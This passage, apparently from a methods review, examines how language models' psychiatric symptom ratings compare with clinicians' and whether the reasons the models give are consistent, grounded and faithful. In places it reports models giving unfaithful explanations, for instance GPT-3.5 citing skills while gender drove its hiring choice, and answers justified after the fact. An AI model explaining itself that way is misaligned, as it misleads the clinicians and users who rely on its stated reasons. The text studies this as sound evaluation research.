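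No design removes an error that all the raters share, because it enters the formulas as person variance. Kishore built such an error into the simulation by making every model give longer answers higher scores. The averaged scores had a dependability of 0.90 and correlated 0.88 with human ratings. Neither number showed the bias, which appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with the length of each answer.

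The depression interviews show signs of a similar problem. Lin's raters flagged talkative participants more often than quieter ones with the same PHQ-8 total. Among people below the cut-off, they more often flagged those with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Participants' scores, averaged over all 330 raters in the variance analysis, explained only 53% of the variance in their questionnaire totals.

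## Agreement between models and clinicians

Part of the variance that Lin's raters left unexplained must come from the questionnaire, because people don't answer it the same way every time. Errors in clinicians' ratings also limit how closely a model can agree with those ratings.

### Errors in the reference standard

Researchers compare models with four main kinds of reference. One is a single clinician's rating, which reflects that clinician's habits and mistakes. A consensus panel removes many of the mistakes, but its members may share a bias from training together. Diagnoses from structured interviews are more repeatable than ordinary clinical ones, though a repeat interview fails to confirm roughly one in five. Self-report is cheaper than any of these but depends on what people notice about themselves and are willing to admit.

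Random errors in a reference limit how well any model can correlate with it. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the formula, which comes from Charles Spearman:

$$r_{XY} = r_T\sqrt{r_X\,r_Y}.$$

Here $r_{XY}$ is the observed correlation, $r_X$ and $r_Y$ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, and $r_T$ is the correlation the measurements would have without random error. Suppose a model's scores have a reliability of 0.95 and a clinician's have a reliability of 0.70. Even if both measure the same thing, so that $r_T$ is 1, the expected correlation is only $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.70} \approx 0.82$.

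Averaging the ratings of three clinicians who each have a reliability of 0.70 raises the reliability to 0.875 and the ceiling on their correlation with the model to 0.91. A model will therefore usually agree better with a panel's average than with its individual members. It can also agree better with a clinician than another clinician does. Two of these clinicians would correlate at 0.70 with each other, but the model could reach 0.82 with either of them because its scores contain less noise.

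The ceiling holds only if the model's and clinician's errors are independent. If a patient jokes about never sleeping, a model and a clinician who read the same transcript may both rate her insomnia too low. Shared mistakes raise the correlation without making either rater more accurate. If the errors in the example correlated at 0.5, the expected correlation would be 0.88.

Models may also share errors with one another. When Lin had every rater select the same number of people, pairs of reasonably accurate raters disagreed on 18% of participants, but raters disagreed with the questionnaire on 24%. The models may have made the same mistakes, or some participants may have understated their symptoms on the questionnaire.

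Errors in a yes-or-no reference diagnosis have a similar effect. Suppose 60 of 200 people have depression, and the reference misses 12 of them and wrongly includes 7 of the others. A model that was right about all 200 would appear to be 90.5% accurate, with a kappa of 0.77.

### A hundred symptoms in three interviews

In a study published in July 2026, Lenz and colleagues used a consensus panel of three senior psychiatrists who train others in the symptom manual. The psychiatrists watched each acted interview separately, then discussed it until they agreed on all 100 symptoms, which took about three hours per video. The 108 clinicians in the comparison were mostly still in training, and each watched one to three of the videos.

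On average, the clinicians matched the panel on 68% of symptoms, but individual results ranged from 36% to 89%. Two clinicians who watched the same video gave a symptom the same rating 65.4% of the time, a figure not corrected for chance.

GPT-5.1 matched the panel on 72% of symptoms overall. It scored 81% on the depression interview (clinicians averaged 79%), 76% on mania (clinicians 68%) and 60% on schizophrenia (clinicians 58%). None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

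The comparison favours GPT-5.1 in two ways. Its answers were majority votes of three runs, while the clinicians were scored individually and then averaged. Taking the most common rating among the clinicians for each symptom gives the right answer for 231 of the 300 symptom ratings (77%), which is better than GPT-5.1's vote. The researchers also chose GPT-5.1 from ten models because it did best on the same three interviews. They acknowledge that this "winner's curse" inflates the result and treat it as an upper bound.

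The clinicians had the manual at hand, so the models might also do better with its definitions. The table shows the share of symptoms on which each model matched the panel.

| Model | Without definitions | With definitions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 70% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 70% | 72% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 67% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67% | 62% |
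| Mistral Large 3 | 64% | 62% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 66% | 53% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 54% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 40% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52% | 49% |

Adding symptom definitions to the prompts slightly improved results for the three models that did best with them and worsened results for six of the other seven. Weaker models may have handled the longer prompts less well, or the definitions may have conflicted with what the models had already learned about the symptoms. With only three interviews, some of the smaller changes are probably noise.

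The errors also differed. The next table compares GPT-5.1's mistakes with those in the clinicians' most common ratings.

| Error | Clinicians | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered "not assessable" when the panel gave a rating | 5 | 37 |
| Gave a rating when the panel answered "not assessable" | 44 | 33 |
| Confused "present" with "absent" | 20 | 14 |
| Total | 69 | 84 |

Lenz and colleagues describe the clinicians as inclined to infer too much and the model as more cautious. This description fits the clinicians well, but GPT-5.1 was less cautious than its frequent use of "not assessable" suggests. It also gave 33 ratings where the panel thought there wasn't enough information.

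Some of the errors come from the study design. The panel and the clinicians watched videos, while the models read transcripts, so a sensible answer of "not assessable" could count as wrong. Excluding the nine symptoms that a rater has to see raised GPT-5.1's accuracy to 85% for depression, 81% for mania and 66% for schizophrenia.

Since GPT-5.1 and the clinicians made partly different mistakes, the researchers simulated using the model to settle disagreements between pairs of clinicians. Its ratings were right for 69% of the disputed symptoms in the depression interview, 71% in mania and 52% in schizophrenia. Board-certified clinicians were right for 63%, 68% and 59%, although only three of them had rated the schizophrenia video. Picking one of the two ratings at random was right 41% to 46% of the time.

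### Depression scores from notes and acted interviews

In a study by Li and colleagues, three psychiatrists and two models read the same 77 notes about patients with major depression and rated current severity from 1 (not ill) to 7 (among the most extremely ill). The psychiatrists had practised together on 70 other notes, and the models' prompt used the same scoring guide.

Weighted kappa between pairs of psychiatrists was 0.77 to 0.78. Between GPT-4o and the psychiatrists, it ranged from about 0.70 to 0.83, depending on the psychiatrist and whether the prompt included worked examples. Llama 4 Maverick's kappa was 0.50 to 0.68 with the psychiatrists but 0.79 with GPT-4o. Agreement between two models can therefore be a poor indicator of their agreement with clinicians.

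The study's main result is a kappa of 0.85 between GPT-4o and the average of the three psychiatrists' ratings (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). This is higher than the psychiatrists' agreement with one another, but an average is easier to agree with because it contains less noise than individual ratings. The researchers also rounded averages up, which would turn ratings of 3, 3 and 4 into a 4. GPT-4o rated 22 notes above the rounded average and 9 below it, so rounding up may have improved its agreement. On the 68 notes where at least two psychiatrists gave the same rating, GPT-4o's kappa with that rating was 0.79.

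Li and colleagues expected a model's agreement with psychiatrists to level off near the psychiatrists' agreement with each other, a weighted kappa of 0.77 to 0.78. But if weighted kappa behaves roughly like a reliability coefficient, Spearman's formula implies that a model without random error could reach about 0.88 with a single psychiatrist.

GPT-4o agreed less with the psychiatrists on notes of below-median length (0.72) than on longer ones (0.92), probably because short notes contain less evidence. A psychiatrist wrote every note and had already decided which of the patient's remarks mattered. The study therefore measures how well a model can interpret a psychiatrist's assessment, which is easier than making one from an interview.

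When actors play the patients, researchers can write the correct score into the script. In the Hamilton scale study by Chang and colleagues, the human experts' totals had an intraclass correlation of 0.99 with the scripted scores, against 0.97 for GPT-4o. Despite the similar correlations, GPT-4o's totals were off by as much as 6 points, while the experts' were never off by more than 2. An error of 6 points could turn a mild score of 7 into a moderate 13. GPT-4o also five times gave a score of 3 on items that only go up to 2, an error that ordinary software could catch.

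The wide spread of total scores across the ten scripts, from 2 to 27, raises both correlations. The experts also had an advantage because they apparently came from the team of three nurses who wrote the scripts and played the patients, so they may have recognized a case even without seeing its scores.

### Interviews with cancer patients

Real patients are harder to score because there is no known correct rating. In *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews* (2026), psychiatrists interviewed 101 people with cancer and, during the interviews, rated up to 39 symptoms and effects on daily life from 0 to 3. Three models then rated the transcripts, which produced 3,931 ratings per model to compare with the psychiatrists' ratings.

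| Model | Intraclass correlation (95% interval) | Mismatches at the clinical cut-off | Share due to ambiguous speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.87 (0.86 to 0.89) | 248 | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 (0.82 to 0.85) | 301 | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.82 (0.79 to 0.84) | 355 | 33% |

When another psychiatrist re-rated 30 of the interviews, the intraclass correlation with the original ratings was 0.91. The models came fairly close to this, but along with the full transcript, each received the passage that the interviewer had tagged while scoring the item. A model given only the transcript would have to find the relevant evidence itself and might do worse.

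The confidence intervals are sound because the researchers resampled patients instead of treating the 3,931 ratings as independent. But the correlations pool different symptoms, so a model can raise its correlation by giving higher ratings to symptoms that are more common in cancer patients. The correlations therefore don't show how well a model would rank 101 patients on a single symptom, such as hopelessness.

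A psychiatrist reviewed every case in which a model's score and the interviewer's fell on opposite sides of the cut-off between 1 and 2. In 29% to 39% of these cases, the psychiatrist judged the patient's words too unclear to show which score was right. The most common cause of the remaining errors was a misapplied severity threshold, typically when the model found the symptom but misjudged whether it was frequent or disabling enough to score a 2. Claude and Gemini mostly set the threshold too low and scored patients too high, while GPT-4o erred about equally in both directions.

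The reviewer could classify a mismatch as ambiguous or as a model's overestimate or underestimate, but had no category for a mistake by the interviewer. Some of the models' "definite" errors may therefore have been the interviewer's mistakes. The reviewer also looked only at mismatches, so the study doesn't show how often patients were just as unclear when the model and interviewer agreed.

### Weaker results from interviews about stress

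*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) reports much less encouraging results. Five models, including GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini, read interviews with 555 people and judged whether each person had an anxiety disorder, depression, PTSD or any current disorder. The reference diagnoses came from a separate Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID).

Accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.86 across models and conditions. A program that judged every participant not to have the condition would score near the top of that range, because most participants didn't have it.

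| Condition | Share diagnosed | Best model's accuracy | Accuracy of the same answer for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety disorder | 27% | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Depression | 15% | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| PTSD | 23% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Any current disorder | 52% | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The models' yes-or-no answers correlated positively with the diagnoses. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures this correlation, ranged from 0.16 to 0.38, where 0 is chance level.

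The interview questions probably explain much of this. The interviewers asked people about the previous day, good and bad events, and times when others had supported or rejected them, but not about symptoms. A firefighter with PTSD who talked about mowing the lawn and a difficult house fire might never mention nightmares.

Zhu and colleagues suggest another cause, that GPT-4.1 mini detected symptoms but gave them too little weight when people also described coping well or having support. They counted keywords in the model's explanations and found more symptom words for the PTSD cases it missed than for those it caught. But the model often names symptoms to rule them out. Their example of a negative answer lists "persistent low mood, anhedonia, hopelessness" as symptoms the person didn't report. If the count included such denials, missed cases would appear to contain plenty of symptom evidence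 even when the model had detected none.

### Why the results differ so much

| Study | What the models read | Reference | Models' result | Clinicians' result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 10 acted interviews | Scores in the script | ICC 0.97 | ICC 0.99 |
| Korean cancer interviews | 101 interviews and tagged passages | The interviewing psychiatrist | ICC 0.82 to 0.87 | ICC 0.91 |
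| Li and colleagues | 77 clinical notes | Average of three psychiatrists who read the notes | Kappa 0.70 to 0.85 | Kappa 0.77 to 0.78, in pairs |
| Lenz and colleagues | 3 acted interviews | Three-expert panel that watched the videos | 49% to 72% correct with definitions | 68% correct |
| Zhu and colleagues | 555 interviews about stress | Separate diagnostic interview | Correlation 0.16 to 0.38 | – |

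Agreement probably depends most on whether the clinician rates the same material that the model read. Suppose the variances are those invented in the first section, 16 for person, 6 for occasion and 1 for run, and the clinician's own rating error has a variance of 4. If the clinician rates the transcript that the model read, both scores reflect the same occasion, and the expected correlation is $22/\sqrt{23 \times 26} = 0.90$. If the clinician interviews the patient on another day, the expected correlation falls to $16/\sqrt{23 \times 26} = 0.65$, even though neither rater's own error has changed.

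Agreement also depends on whether anyone asked about the symptoms. A Hamilton interview covers almost everything needed to score the Hamilton scale. Similar coverage may also help explain why open models do fairly well at scoring the MADRS from interviews built around that scale. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025), the model tended to score symptoms too low when people hadn't mentioned them in an open conversation. For *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (2026), Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues asked 108 people to talk for about a minute a day about the day's most significant event. Scores averaged over six models, including GPT-5, correlated 0.42 on average with people's own ratings of the same kinds of problem. That is good for a few minutes of speech, but far below the figures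 from clinical interviews.

An interviewer's questions can also give away the answer. Lin's models ranked participants slightly better than chance (median AUC 0.59) when they read only the interviewer's side of the conversation. The hints may be stronger when the clinician who conducts the interview also provides the reference rating, since a psychiatrist who suspects depression will ask more about it.

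As explained earlier, agreement also depends on the range of severity in the sample and on whether totals or single items are compared. The choice of models matters too. Zhu and colleagues used mostly small, inexpensive ones, so a stronger model might narrow the gap, although it couldn't identify symptoms that nobody mentioned.

### Testing whether a model can stand in for a clinician

Radiologists face a similar problem when they want to replace one kind of scan with another but can't know the right answer. *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard* describes a solution called interchangeability. Researchers measure how often readers agree when they all use the current method, then how often they agree when one of them uses the new method. If the frequency and types of disagreement are similar, the new method can replace the old one.

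For a model, this means having several clinicians rate the same patients from the same material. *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy* uses a simple measure, the individual equivalence index, which becomes

$$\text{index} = \text{clinician–clinician agreement} - \text{model–clinician agreement}.$$

In an invented example, three psychiatrists and a model each decide whether each of 200 people has depression. The psychiatrists are unanimous about 146 people and split two to one about the other 54. All three pairs of psychiatrists agree in a unanimous case and only one pair agrees in a split case, so their average pairwise agreement is $(146 + 54/3)/200 = 82\%$.

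The model matches 130 of the 146 unanimous decisions. In the split cases, it matches the two psychiatrists who agreed 36 times and the third 18 times. Its average agreement with a psychiatrist is therefore $(130 + 24 + 6)/200 = 80\%$, and the index is 2 percentage points.

Resampling patients would give a 95% interval of about −2 to 6 points. If the clinic had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to 5 points, this study would be too small to show that the model meets that limit. With 800 people and the same proportions, the interval would be roughly 0 to 4, and the model would meet it. Someone should still review the 16 people about whom the model contradicted all three psychiatrists. If most of them were suicidal and the model missed it, a small average difference would not be reassuring.

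For severity scores, *A formal validation of a deep learning-based automated workflow*, a study of heart ultrasound, compares squared differences instead:

$$\text{IEC} = \frac{Q_{TR} - Q_{RR}}{Q_{RR}/2}.$$

$Q_{RR}$ is the average squared difference between two experts' measurements of the same patient, and $Q_{TR}$ is the average squared difference between the software's measurement and an expert's. The coefficient is 0 if the software differs from experts as much as they differ from one another, and negative if it differs less. If the average squared difference were 8 between psychiatrists' depression scores and 10 between a model's scores and theirs, the coefficient would be 0.5.

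*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether a language model can replace human raters. It leaves out each rater in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining raters at least as well as the omitted person did. The model passes if it meets this standard for at least half of the raters. The test needs three or more raters and 50 to 100 cases. It gives the model a small allowance because human ratings cost more. That allowance is reasonable for sorting product reviews but hard to justify for rating suicide risk.

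That test requires the same people to rate all the cases, which busy clinicians rarely do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human ratings for each case, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement in the group falls by more than a set margin. About 100 cases are often enough. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, models passed in 35% of the combinations tested, or 47% when each model used its best prompting method.

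By default, Omar and colleagues' method lets disagreement rise by 10%, so the margin is wider when clinicians agree less. If the clinicians' alpha is 0.90, the mixed group's can fall to 0.89, but if it is 0.30, the mixed group's can fall to 0.23. A model can therefore qualify more easily on diagnoses where clinicians are unreliable. All these tests also reward agreement with clinicians even when the clinicians share a bias. In New York in 1971, a model that copied the broad American concept of schizophrenia would have passed, while one that applied a narrower and perhaps better concept would have failed.

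Of the studies above, Li and colleagues' study comes closest to a fair test, because three psychiatrists and the models read the same notes. GPT-4o's lowest kappa with a psychiatrist was 0.70 (interval 0.58 to 0.80), and a pair of psychiatrists reached 0.77 (interval 0.66 to 0.84). The overlap between these intervals doesn't establish that the model is interchangeable with a psychiatrist. Establishing that would require an interval for the difference between the two kappas, which could still be wide with only 77 notes.

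## Whether the reasons stay the same when the diagnosis does

The tests for replacing a clinician compare only ratings, so a model could pass them even if its reasons change from run to run. Suppose the model gives the invented woman a PHQ-8 total of 11 twice, citing her sleep, job and cooking the first time and her cooking, tiredness and guilt the second. A clinician who reads the first explanation might start by treating insomnia, while one who reads the second might ask what she feels guilty about.

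### Four properties of an explanation

| Property | What it requires | How it could fail for the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | The reasons stay the same across runs, wordings or models | One run cites sleep and the next cites guilt |
| Grounded | The transcript contains what the model cites | The model cites poor appetite, which she never mentioned |
| Clinically correct | The cited facts support the rating | The model treats one late night at a wedding as insomnia |
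| Faithful | The cited facts determined the rating | The model cites her sleep, but her age drove the score |

An explanation can have some of these properties and lack others. In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) found cases where a note that the patient had no recent travel increased a model's support for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. If the model had cited the lack of travel as a reason, its explanation would have been grounded and faithful but medically wrong.

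A common measure of consistency is the Jaccard overlap, the number of items that two sets share divided by the number of different items in the two sets together:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The woman's two explanations cite three words each and share one, "cooking". Together they cite five different words, so the overlap is 1/5, or 0.2. Even if they shared two words, the overlap would be only 0.5.

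Software can check groundedness by searching the transcript for each cited phrase, which is easy but crude. The search would find "hopeless" in "I'm not hopeless", and if it matches parts of words, it would also find "erm" in "term". A person who knows the disorder has to check clinical correctness.

Reading an explanation isn't enough to judge whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) credits Jacovi and Goldberg with separating faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a reader. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference in *Walk the Talk?*. They asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times whether a man or a woman was better qualified for a nursing job, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the two candidates' genders and changed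 nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations were all misleading in the same way, because they cited age, traits and skills but never mentioned gender.

The usual test of faithfulness changes the input and watches the answer. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) describes two measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives its original answer, then

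$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\text{full text}) - p(\text{text without the cited parts}),$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\text{full text}) - p(\text{cited parts alone}).$$

Suppose a model diagnoses depression with a probability of 0.90. If removing the sentences it cited lowers the probability to 0.30, comprehensiveness is 0.60. If keeping only those sentences gives a probability of 0.85, sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a coarser version of these measures that records only whether the answer changed.

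### Scores and cited words from 111 speakers

In May 2026, Loweimi and colleagues measured how consistent models' scores and reasons were in their study of anxiety and depression. Three small open models rated each of the 111 speakers three times from each of four transcripts, at a temperature of about 0.7. A person made one transcript of each recording, and three versions of Whisper made the others, getting 8.6%, 9.3% and 10.1% of words wrong.

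| Model | Repeat-run ICC | Cited words found in the transcript | Word overlap between runs (depression) | Word overlap with other models (depression) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.89 to 0.93 | 93% to 94% | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.95 to 0.96 | 94% to 95% | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 to 0.82 | 77% to 81% | 0.21 | 0.12 |

The ICCs cover both scales and all the transcripts, and the other columns are for human transcripts. Speech-recognition errors hardly affected Phi-4 and Gemma, but they made Llama much less consistent. Its repeat-run ICC fell from 0.75 on human transcripts to 0.36 on those from the smallest Whisper model for anxiety, and from 0.82 to 0.38 for depression. (The abstract gives a fall from 0.82 to 0.36, which compares a depression figure with an anxiety figure.) All three runs used the same faulty transcript, so the errors must have made Llama's random draws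 matter more, perhaps by spreading its probabilities more evenly across the scores.

Loweimi and colleagues also report significant differences between Llama's three runs on those transcripts and interpret them as systematic. That interpretation is hard to believe, because nothing distinguishes a first run from a third. They ran 24 such tests, and about one would be significant by chance.

Llama's scores also correlated less with the anxiety questionnaire on the worst transcripts (0.34 instead of 0.45). Extra noise between runs explains most of the drop. By the Spearman–Brown formula for averages of three runs and Spearman's formula for the ceiling on a correlation, that noise alone would lower the correlation from 0.45 to about 0.38.

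The reasons were much less stable than the scores. The words that a model cited in different runs overlapped by 0.41 to 0.67 for anxiety and 0.21 to 0.62 for depression. The words cited by different models overlapped by only 0.22 to 0.25 for anxiety and 0.07 to 0.17 for depression, even though the models' average scores correlated with one another at 0.62 to 0.87.

Loweimi and colleagues conclude that the models' predictions agree far more than their reasons do, and put the gap at 0.5 to 0.7. That gap doesn't mean much, because it subtracts a Jaccard overlap from a correlation, and the two are on different scales. Suppose two models use the same 20 phrases to reach identical scores, but each lists five of them at random. The Jaccard overlap between their lists would be only about 0.15 on average.

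A model's overlap with itself between runs is a better baseline. The words Llama cited for depression overlapped by only 0.21 between its own runs, so its overlap of 0.12 with other models is not a large drop. Gemma's overlap fell much further, from 0.62 between runs to 0.10 with other models, so Gemma seems to have its own set of words that it tends to cite.

Some of the cited words may have come from the prompt. It gave "lack of motivation" as an example of a sign of depression, and Llama often cited that phrase although the speaker hadn't used it. An exact search counts the phrase as ungrounded, even if it fairly summarizes what the person said. The prompt also listed "erm" first among its examples of hesitation, and "erm" was prominent among the words each of the three models cited for anxiety. Shared examples like these could be one reason the models' cited words overlapped more for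 anxiety than for depression.

The study has "evidence faithfulness" in its title, but its keyword measures cover only groundedness and consistency. Whisper's transcripts happen to test the effect of deleting a cited word, because Whisper tends to drop "erm", the word Phi-4 cited most for anxiety. Phi-4's anxiety scores changed by an average of only 0.7 to 0.9 points on a 21-point scale, and some of that change was noise between runs. This is a weak hint that "erm" mattered less than the explanations implied, because Whisper also changed other words and many speakers may have rarely said "erm".

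### Synonyms or different reasons

Exact matching treats "can't sleep" and "awake all night" as different reasons, so a low overlap could come from wording alone. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, September 2026) provides some evidence that wording matters a great deal. Six models answered 150 questions from MedQA, a dataset in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The questions covered general medicine, including surgery and pediatrics, and didn't test psychiatric assessment. Each model answered every question ten times at temperature 0.7, wrote out its reasoning and listed the main clinical concepts behind its answer.

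The concept lists from different runs of the same model overlapped by only 0.03 to 0.14. One run might list "cardiac anomalies" and another "overriding great vessel" for the same heart defect. But when the researchers compared the written reasoning by meaning, the average similarity was 0.66 to 0.89 out of 1. They used software that converts each text into numbers, with similar numbers for texts with related meanings.

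The high similarity doesn't prove that the reasons were the same, because two explanations of one case share most of their subject matter even if they disagree. For example, "she sleeps badly because she is depressed" and "she sleeps badly, but she isn't depressed" would probably count as very similar. To interpret the figure, a researcher would need to know how similar the explanations are when the model reaches different answers about the same patient.

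For depression, sorting the cited phrases by symptom would be more informative. Suppose one run cites "up half the night", "can't face cooking" and "worn out", and another cites "barely sleeps", "no interest in meals" and "no energy". The lists share no phrases, so their overlap is 0. If a clinician codes each phrase by PHQ-8 symptom, both lists contain poor sleep, loss of interest and tiredness, and the overlap is 1. If the second run had cited "worthless", "can't concentrate" and "no energy", the coded overlap would be 0.2, reflecting a change in the reasons and not only in the wording.

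Coding raises the overlap expected by chance. Two random choices of three symptoms out of eight overlap by 0.26 on average, which is higher than any between-model figure in the speech study. Calculating kappa for each symptom would correct for this.

Without such coding, the figures of 0.07 to 0.25 show that the models cited different words, but not how often they had different clinical reasons.

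### Whether stable answers have less faithful reasons

Bolla and colleagues also tested faithfulness by removing each cited concept from the question in turn and asking the model again. Their causal faithfulness score, the share of cited concepts whose removal changed the answer, was only 23.3%, although the mean of the six models' published averages is about 25%.

The more consistently a model answered a question, the lower its causal faithfulness score tended to be (correlation −0.47). The correlation was negative for all six models. Correct answers also had lower faithfulness scores than incorrect ones (0.21 versus 0.40). Bolla and colleagues suggest that a model that answers consistently may be using the same shortcut each time and adding plausible reasons afterwards.

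However, the causal faithfulness score would probably fall as answers became more stable, even if every explanation were faithful. A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms. Suppose a rater follows this rule exactly and cites every symptom it counts. If a patient has seven symptoms, removing any one leaves six, so the diagnosis never changes and the score is 0. If a patient has exactly five, removing any one reverses the diagnosis and the score is 1. The rater is equally faithful in both cases but scores lower on the clearer one, where a real model would be more likely to repeat its answer.

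Redundant evidence has this effect in other tasks too. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a model classified a short Portuguese request to be notified about calendar events with a probability of 0.9999, and deleting any single word made no difference. In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) tested how well deleting one passage at a time finds the evidence that people had marked in a document. This approach trailed their own method by 1 to 5 percentage points when one marked passage clearly affected the answer on its own, and by 20 to 42 points when no single passage did.

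An answer-change score also misses partial effects. When Liao and colleagues removed a family history of myasthenia gravis, a muscle disorder, two models' preference for that diagnosis fell sharply, but only one of them changed its top diagnosis. In their main experiment, deleting facts one at a time captured 18% of the strength of the effects found by testing combinations of up to three facts.

Random variation between runs could also produce a negative correlation. Bolla and colleagues describe querying the model once after each deletion, so an unstable answer might change whether or not the deleted concept mattered. OpenBioLLM gave the same answer in about 73% of its ordinary runs. If the new queries used the same temperature, about 27% of them would give a different answer even with nothing deleted, close to the measured score of 28%. For MedGemma, the two figures were 4% and 23%, so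 random variation can't explain the whole score for the more stable models.

In their worked example, the question describes a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, and GPT-4o mini cited DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism among its reasons. Both count as causal because removing them changed the answer. But neither term appears in the printed case description, so it isn't clear what the researchers removed.

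Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared human judgments with a similar score, which measures how much a model's answer depends on each step of its written reasoning. Faithful reasoning should score higher, but among correct answers the score averaged 0.23 for reasoning that people had judged faithful and 0.41 for reasoning that they had judged to be an after-the-fact justification. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again. The human labels are a weak standard, since the labellers couldn't see what produced the answer either, but the result is another reason to doubt that a low score means an unfaithful explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) had warned against measuring faithfulness by how often answers change, because the results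 it got that way closely followed the models' accuracy.

The correlation of −0.47 is therefore poor evidence that stable answers have less faithful reasons. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that redundant clues may remain after a deletion, and they recommend deleting several concepts together. Their simpler finding, that most of the cited concepts weren't individually necessary, is more useful because it means that no single cited concept should be presented as the reason for the answer.

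A fairer test would remove all the cited evidence at once and measure how much the score changes. Suppose a model gives a transcript an average PHQ-8 total of 16 over five runs. The average falls to 7 without the cited sentences, but only to 15 without an equal number of uncited ones. The cited sentences clearly mattered, even though removing just one of them might have lowered the total only to 14, which is still a positive screen. Repeating the runs helps separate real changes from noise, and removing uncited sentences shows the effect of shortening the transcript. The edited text should also read naturally, because deleting words can produce input unlike the model's training data, as *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) notes. Matton and colleagues avoid much of this problem by having another model rewrite the text, and they compare answers over repeated runs. But they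 change one concept at a time, so redundant evidence can still hide an effect.

### Checking a model's claims about trauma

None of these faithfulness tests used psychiatric interviews, but *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) did check a model's reasons against what patients said. The data came from 1,437 people who had responded to the World Trade Center attacks and later recorded answers to questions about their lives. The models estimated each person's score on a PTSD questionnaire (range 17 to 85).

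To check the model's reasons, the researchers took the explanations Llama-3.1-70B had written for its scores on 50 transcripts. GPT-5 split these explanations into 359 claims, such as that the person mentioned trouble concentrating. Three trained graduate students judged whether the person's words supported each claim and whether the model's inference was correct.

By majority vote, the annotators found support in the transcript for 95.3% of the claims, with 88.9% directly mentioned and 6.4% reasonable to infer. They judged 88.6% of the inferences correct. At least one annotator objected to the support for 9.2% of the claims and to the inference in 18.9%.

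The annotators agreed on 94.8% of judgments about whether claims were supported and 90.9% of judgments about whether inferences were correct, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.42 and 0.58, respectively. The gap is again due to the prevalence problem, because nearly all the claims were acceptable. Still, the published figures imply that when one annotator called a claim unsupported, a second agreed only about 45% of the time. For incorrect inferences, the figure was about 63%. The study therefore gives good evidence that most claims were acceptable, but much weaker evidence about which ones weren't.

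For a third question, the raters judged whether the model had rated severity too high, too low or about right, given the claim. Their agreement was barely above chance (alpha 0.04), and Kaliosis and colleagues dropped the question. Two other graduate students, who rated the total severity of 187 people from transcripts, had an intraclass correlation of 0.96. They had first practised on 70 interviews with the true questionnaire scores revealed, so the comparison isn't fair. But it suggests that people, like models, can agree closely on a total without agreeing on how much a particular reason should count.

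Kaliosis and colleagues call this a check of faithfulness, but it measured whether the claims were grounded and clinically correct. The annotators couldn't tell whether the claims had influenced the score. Checking claims one by one also misses omissions. If a man describes nightmares about the attacks and the model leaves them out of its explanation, every claim in the explanation could still be supported and correct. A well-supported claim can also accompany a wrong score, as in the Korean cancer interviews, where models often found the right symptom but misjudged its severity.

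The study ran each model once per transcript at temperature 0, so it cannot show whether a second run would have given the same reasons.

### Using explanations to judge reliability

A clinic that wants to know whether a model's diagnoses are repeatable should compare the diagnoses, and it doesn't need explanations to do so. In Lin's study, agreement between scores across runs and rewordings was a useful sign of accuracy even though the raters gave no reasons. In the speech study, the models with more consistent scores also cited more consistent words, but with only three models, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six.

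Loweimi and colleagues recommend trusting only the words that several runs or models cite. This would remove some stray reasons, but runs and models can share a mistake about a reason just as they can about a diagnosis. The rule would have kept "erm", for example, which they point out has causes other than anxiety in older speakers.

Inconsistent reasons are more useful as a warning about the scores for individual symptoms. If the woman's total stays at 11 but the model cites sleep in one run and guilt in another, her item scores may be changing too, and a clinician should compare them across runs before deciding what to treat.

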